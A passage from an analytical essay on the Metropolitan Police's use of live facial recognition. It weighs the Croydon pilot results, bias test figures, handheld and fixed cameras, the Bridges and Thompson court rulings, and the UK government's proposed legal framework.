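| 2026 log, 6 January to 16 October | About 4.6 million | About 2,900 | 17 | About 1,500 |

Those arrested in Croydon included a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. Her arrest is good evidence for the Met's case, because ordinary policing had not found her in that time. Another 37 arrests were for breaking conditions set by a court, which are hard to enforce if officers rarely meet the people concerned. The Met also says that no one has ever been arrested because of a false LFR alert.

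Big Brother Watch responded to the annual report by saying that most people flagged by LFR were not wanted for arrest. The figures are consistent with that, since fewer than half the alerts led to an arrest, but most of the others were not mistakes. Watchlists also include people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check that they are obeying their conditions. Garbett counted 925 people whom police stopped in 2025 without taking further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. The 2026 log has about 1,050 alerts marked "no action", but it does not show how many of them led to a stop.

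### What arrest counts leave out

An arrest count cannot show how many of those arrested the police would have caught anyway, or what else the officers would have achieved. They could have visited wanted people's home addresses or patrolled the same street without cameras. To show that LFR is a better use of officers' time, the Met would need to compare it with these methods on arrests per officer-hour and, preferably, the seriousness of the offences.

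The figure of one arrest every 35 minutes does not do this, because it counts the time the cameras were running, not the time officers spent. If 15 officers took part in a session, each arrest would have taken nearly nine officer-hours. When Garbett asked how many officers attend deployments, the Met said it could not give exact figures because of the deployments' "dynamic nature". The Mayor told her that nobody collates the specific costs, since LFR supports wider operations, and that the Met had never submitted a business case.

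The Met also reports that crime in the pilot area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and violence against women and girls by 21%. It gives no figures for a similar area without fixed cameras, so the fall could be part of a wider trend. The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime often falls without any intervention in places chosen when it is unusually high. The Met had also already been sending LFR vans to Croydon in the previous year, so the figures don't compare a period with LFR to one without it.

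The cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months. They could still have reduced crime if the people arrested were prolific offenders, but the published results cannot separate that effect from other effects. A fair test would randomly assign similar hotspots to LFR or to the same number of officers working without it. Nearly seven years of operational use have produced good evidence about false alerts but very little about LFR's effect on crime, which weakens Gikay's argument against a pause.

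### Bias in live systems and stored-image searches

In summer 2022, the National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's live system by having volunteers walk through the crowd at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). Researchers later ran the video against a list of 178,000 police images, which gave the software far more chances to make a mistake than a normal watchlist would.

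At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three White. Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes, and the difference between groups was statistically significant. At 0.6 it wrongly matched seven, four Asian and three Black. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at that setting, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge read the results the same way. But White volunteers made 45% of the passes, so about three of the seven would have been White if ethnicity made no difference. With so few errors, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the groups face an equal risk of a wrong match.

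The Met used a setting of 0.64 throughout the 2026 log, and the test produced no false matches at that setting. This is a real safeguard, but it also means the software misses more people on its list. With the same face-detection settings, it recognised 85% of the volunteers on the list at 0.6 and 79% at 0.64. The test included about 4,000 passes by people who were not on the list, which is too few to compare ethnic groups at the current setting, where the Met now records about one false alert for every 270,000 faces.

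Evidence on that comparison has to come from operational use. In the Met's annual figures, eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the software were equally likely to misidentify anyone, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would be below 5% unless about half the people scanned were Black. That seems unlikely across all the Met's sites, so the figures suggest that Black passers-by faced a higher risk of being falsely flagged.

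They cannot show how much higher, or why. The cause could be the software, or the watchlist could have included many Black people, giving a Black passer-by more similar faces to be confused with. The risk to any one person was tiny. The 17 false alerts in the 2026 log would nearly triple the sample, but the log does not include ethnicity.

Much larger differences appear in a test of another system, the software that police forces use to search images on the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how often it returned a match for someone not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, including 9.9% for Black women. At 0.9 there were no false matches. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), trained staff check every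 result, and the department has bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

These figures are serious, but the Met's live cameras use different software, so the figures are not evidence about those cameras. The people at risk are also different. A mistaken live alert can lead officers to stop a passer-by within seconds, whereas a mistaken database match can draw someone with an old custody photograph into an investigation.

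### Fixed cameras and phones

In June 2026 the Met announced that it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing "will fail" if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Foot reported that dozens of cameras would scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. On that estimate, they could scan as many people in a few days as the Croydon pilot did in six months.

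Big Brother Watch had warned in March, in *Met police to trial Orwellian face scanning app* (2026), that the Met's pilots "quietly become permanent fixtures". Croydon bears this out, although the Met announced openly when the pilot ended that the fixed cameras would become part of its regular deployments.

In November the Met began a six-month trial of handheld facial recognition. A hundred officers can photograph a suspect with a phone, without consent, and check the photograph against about one million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), a digest of surveillance news. Officers choose whom to photograph, unlike with LFR, where cameras scan a crowd. The Mayor's office says the technology will let officers check identities on the spot instead of taking people to a police station, according to Hackney Citizen's *Met Police trialling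 use of handheld facial recognition technology, mayor confirms*. For someone who would otherwise face arrest, a photograph that the police delete if there is no match may be less intrusive.

The danger is that officers will also use handheld facial recognition on people they would never have arrested. Big Brother Watch (2026) says the phones could turn people into "walking ID cards". It found that Black and Asian people made up almost a quarter of those scanned with the phones in South Wales, but only 7% of the population. That comparison does not account for who was in the places where officers used the phones, but the gap is large enough that the Met needs to track the same figures in London.

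In the National Physical Laboratory's 2022 test, handheld searches found the right person every time if that person was in the database. The version tested had no similarity threshold, so a search for someone with no police record would still have produced a list of the nearest faces, and the officer would have had to recognise that all of them were wrong.

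## Whether existing law is enough: the Bridges and Thompson rulings and the government's plan

The Met responds to calls for new law by saying that it already has the power to use LFR, and that its use is limited by human rights, data protection and equality law and by its own published policy. Courts have ruled on parts of this argument twice. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, and in 2026 the High Court found the Met's policy lawful. The main question in both cases was whether the force had set out clearly enough whom it would look for and where.

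### The Bridges case

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the first case with Liberty's support, and the Court of Appeal decided it in 2020 as *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. He complained about two deployments. In December 2017 the police parked a camera van on a busy shopping street, with watchlists of 382 people wanted on warrants and 537 suspects. The software raised ten alerts, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. In March 2018 they pointed cameras at the entrance to a defence trade fair where Bridges was protesting. The only alert correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report the year before, and the police took no action.

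Bridges was not on a watchlist and no officer spoke to him. He objected to the scan itself. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments.

The High Court dismissed his claim in September 2019. It accepted that scanning a face interferes with privacy even if the software deletes the data almost at once, but found the rules adequate and both deployments proportionate. On appeal, nobody disputed its finding that the police had a common law power to use LFR. That finding went against the view of Fussey and Murray, who had thought the power too vague.

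On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for Bridges on three of his five grounds. The most important was that the force's use of LFR was not "in accordance with the law", because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One force document allowed watchlists to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. On location, the force offered little more than a statement that it had used LFR at all kinds of events, from concerts to indoor arenas, which did not limit where officers could use it in future.

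The judges held that a force's own policy can count as "law" for this purpose if the force publishes it and it properly limits officers' discretion. They did not tell Parliament to fill the gap, and they declined to decide whether the rules should be national or local. Police forces could therefore make LFR lawful by rewriting their own documents.

Bridges also won on the data protection impact assessment. The force had written it on the basis that LFR did not infringe privacy rights. The court found that it did, so the assessment was inadequate.

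The Court of Appeal separately found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether what they do could discriminate. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, although nobody had proved that it was. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 98.5% of the false ones were for white people, but he did not know the ethnicity of everyone who had walked past, so he could not tell whether any group faced a higher risk. The manufacturer said it had trained the software on a representative mix of faces, but kept the details confidential. The court held that a force cannot leave this duty to its supplier. It also held that having an officer check each alert was not enough, because people misidentify faces too.

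One of the two grounds that failed concerned a policy document required by the Data Protection Act 2018, which came into force after both deployments. The other was proportionality, which the judges decided even though they had already found the deployments unlawful and did not need to. They weighed the benefits of LFR against the effect on Bridges, which they considered negligible. His lawyers wanted them to count the effect on everyone else in the crowd too, but the judges replied that a very slight impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

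This seems a weak argument. The police make arrests with LFR by scanning a whole crowd, so it is odd to count all the arrests on one side and only one scan on the other. But Bridges had complained about the effect on himself at two particular events. The court accepted that it might be right to weigh the effect on everyone if somebody challenged a general policy.

The ruling did not ban LFR. Both sides agreed that the only remedy needed was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The force could correct all three faults with a tighter policy, a better assessment and a proper check for bias. The force did not seek to appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020).

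### The stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of crime, and police stopped him. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that the software had matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

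The officers doubted they had the right man but questioned him anyway, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos. Brothers are hard for any face-matching software to tell apart, but the officers' behaviour looks like the "presumption to intervene" that Fussey and Murray had described five years earlier.

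Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch went to court that May. Carlo said she had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's Coronation because the Met had announced it would use LFR there. This is direct evidence that LFR can deter protest, though it comes from someone who follows the technology much more closely than most people.

The Met had the case paused while it reviewed its policy, accepting that parts of the old one were unclear and could seem more permissive than it intended. It published a new policy on 11 September 2024 and later paid Thompson a settlement. The claimants then challenged the new policy, so no court ruled on the one in force when officers stopped Thompson.

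Big Brother Watch credits the legal action for the change. But the Met had decided on a review in March, two months before the claim, though more than three years after the *Bridges* ruling.

### The Met's 2024 policy

The new policy allows LFR only for the purposes in this table, which simplifies the watchlist categories.

| Purpose | Where cameras can go | Who can be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
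| Crime hotspot | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres | Suspects in the types of crime common there, suspects in any serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and some people under court orders or public protection arrangements |
| Missing-person hotspot | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres | All missing people the Met is looking for |
| Protecting national infrastructure, or an event under threat | Within about 300 metres of the site, or near its transport links | People with terrorism convictions, suspects who threaten public safety, people wanted by the courts, and several similar groups |
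| Specific intelligence | Where a listed person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime |

An authorising officer must also find each deployment proportionate, meaning that it is likely to achieve its purpose, that no less intrusive method would do, and that it strikes a fair balance with people's rights. This requirement is similar to the panel's condition that the police justify each deployment separately.

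Big Brother Watch says the Met removed broad watchlist categories covering victims, associates of other people on the list and people at "risk of harm". Officers can still list vulnerable people and victims of serious crime, but only if specific intelligence suggests the person will be nearby.

### How much of London the policy covers

The claimants concentrated on the definition of crime hotspots, which they said was so wide that the Met could put cameras in almost any busy part of London. They relied on calculations by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London.

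Utley first estimated that hotspots covered 47% of the Met's area and their access routes another 38%, or 85% in total. The Met objected that he had included back gardens, private buildings and the River Thames. He then limited the analysis to roads, tracks and paths, which gave 52% for hotspots and 10% for access routes, or 62% in total. The Met put hotspots at 25% of London, and the parts of them where it could physically use LFR at 7.6%.

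Much of the gap between the two figures comes from their different denominators. The Met's 7.6% is a share of all the land in London, including land where police could not put a camera. Utley's 62% appears to be a share of roads and paths, which is more useful to people who want to know how much of the city they can walk through without risking a scan.

The two sides also disagreed about how much of London the hotspots cover. An area can qualify by being in the top quarter either for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. If few places met both tests, hotspots would cover nearly half of London, as Utley found. A single ranking would produce the Met's figure of 25%. This may explain much of the difference, though Utley also used public data and divided the map differently.

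### Why the Met won

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports and dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They saw "no inherent link" between the area a policy covers and whether it is lawful. The legal test is whether officers have so much discretion that the use of the power depends on their will instead of on rules. A policy can pass or fail that test regardless of how much of a city it covers. The Met's decision to use the top quarter rather than the top tenth was a policy choice that the claimants had not challenged.

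The claimants also objected that officers could use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot. The judges took the phrase to mean the Met's collective knowledge of crime in London rather than one officer's hunch. They understood that this knowledge would be used specifically to decide whether an area is in the top quarter.

The claimants mainly argued that the policy did not require people on a watchlist to have a connection with the place where the cameras were. Someone who lived and committed crimes in south-west London could be on a list used in the north-east. The Met's barrister accepted that several categories, including people wanted by the courts, needed no such connection. The judges answered that the rules on purpose and proportionality still prevented arbitrary use, and that adding these names to a list made no difference to the intrusion on innocent people.

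That last point is doubtful. At the Met's old threshold, the National Physical Laboratory found one false alert for every 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 people. The judgment itself records that the rate was only one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The risk is much lower at the Met's present threshold, but a longer list still gives each passer-by more people to be mistaken for.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that oversees equality law, intervened in the case. It accepted that responsible use of LFR could help tackle crime, but asked the judges to treat the technology as more intrusive than the court had in *Bridges*. The judges were not persuaded that the technology had changed significantly. The Commission's statistician looked at 130 deployments under the new policy, in which the Met scanned 1.7 million faces. The average watchlist had 15,537 entries,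 of which the police found 0.06%, or about nine people.

The judges were probably right on the narrow question before them. The Met's policy has real criteria for who can be put on a watchlist and where the cameras can be used, which the South Wales documents almost entirely lacked. In *AI and Policing*, on the Panopticon blog, the barrister Hannah Slarks points out that the Met had a big advantage because it could read in *Bridges* exactly what had worried the Court of Appeal. Her colleagues at the chambers that runs the blog represented the Met.

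### What the claimants did not argue

Thompson and Carlo did not argue that LFR is unlawful in principle, that the Met's policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached the equality duty. They suggested that the Met might deploy the cameras disproportionately in areas where many ethnic minority Londoners live, but the judges found this "no more than faintly asserted".

The judges left other questions open too. They agreed that coincidence did not easily explain why some watchlists were exactly the same size, and that the Met might have used the same list in different places. But they did not rule on this, because the claim challenged only the Met's policy and not how the Met applied it. They also declined to consider what permanent cameras like those in Croydon might lead to, calling it speculation.

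William Page, who teaches at Birmingham Law School, criticised the claim as too narrow in a post for Inforrm. He wrote that the court had decided only whether the Met's use of LFR was foreseeable, not whether it was necessary. He called the weak discrimination argument a missed opportunity and thought the policy's legality still rested on "an incomplete legal analysis".

He is right about what remains undecided, but the claimants had good reasons for their choice. Their lead barrister, Dan Squires, had also represented Bridges, winning on discretion but losing on proportionality. An equality claim about the software would have been harder than in 2020, because the Met now had independent test results. But those results don't show whether the Met sends its cameras to some communities more than others, and Slarks expects discrimination to be "fertile ground" for future cases.

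Thompson said after the judgment that he intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch started raising money for the appeal. Unless a higher court overturns the ruling, it remains legal authority that the 2024 policy is clear enough, but it does not settle whether any particular deployment is justified.

### Who writes the limits

The two rulings are compatible. The courts ask whether a force has clear, published rules that prevent arbitrary use. The real disagreement is over whether the police should write those rules and whether the rules are strict enough, which the courts do not assess. For example, if the Met redefined a hotspot as any area in the top half for crime, its policy might be just as clear, but many more Londoners could find cameras on their street.

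People who think existing law is sufficient can reply that police can improve their policies quickly. In July 2024 the Met raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64, without having to wait for Parliament. Courts can still strike down a deployment that is disproportionate or discriminatory.

But the Met could lower the threshold again just as easily. A court can act only if somebody sues, can pay for the case and raises the right point. Thompson and Carlo waited almost two years for a judgment that did not settle whether the Met reuses its watchlists.

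### The government's plan

In *Bridges*, the Home Secretary's lawyers joined South Wales Police in defending the existing rules, but the government now wants to replace them. It consulted the public from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and published its response on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), announced the same day, called the present law a "vast patchwork system" in need of clear and consistent rules.

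The Home Office's response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), proposes a statute with specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use biometrics. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing oversight bodies, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government also intends the law to help the police adopt new surveillance technology, and it is spending £11 million to triple the number of LFR vans.

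The new body could not itself ban a force from using LFR, but in extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction. That would still be much stronger than the panel's advice. The government would also mandate independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, which would make the check that South Wales Police neglected a routine requirement. A statutory code of practice would contain more detailed rules.

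The proposal most relevant to the *Thompson* case is a law that would let police use LFR only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". Bridges's lawyers had asked for something similar, but the courts did not think human rights law required it. The Met's watchlists are so long that an officer could honestly believe someone on them might be on almost any busy street. A rule requiring reasonable grounds to expect particular people at a particular place would restrict hotspot deployments much more.

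Al Murray, who directs the policing body PoliceAI, welcomed the prospect of a clearer framework that would help forces adopt the technology consistently. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, also supported legal safeguards and independent oversight. The Home Office quoted both in its announcement, so they are not a fair sample of police opinion, but their comments suggest that senior figures in policing see legislation as a help to LFR rather than a threat.

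Civil liberties groups are more wary and have called police use of LFR "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. In April Big Brother Watch said it was "encouraging" that ministers would put a framework before Parliament but "alarming" that they were expanding use of the technology at the same time. Ryder had feared that the technology would spread before the law caught up.

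The most detailed reply came on 17 November in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). The Commissioner, William Webster, supported the plan and welcomed the new body's proposed compliance powers, but said the plan lacked detail in key areas. He asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a use of the technology was effective and acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money. He had also seen forces using LFR in different ways, as the Information Commissioner had predicted in 2019.

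Webster also asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. That division will largely determine who sets the limits. If the Act defines who can be put on a watchlist and where cameras can be placed, neither the police nor ministers could loosen those rules without Parliament. If the Act leaves those rules to the code, the government would write them in consultation with the new regulator, and could presumably change them more easily.

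The government plans to legislate through its Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament when Webster wrote. The bill would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).
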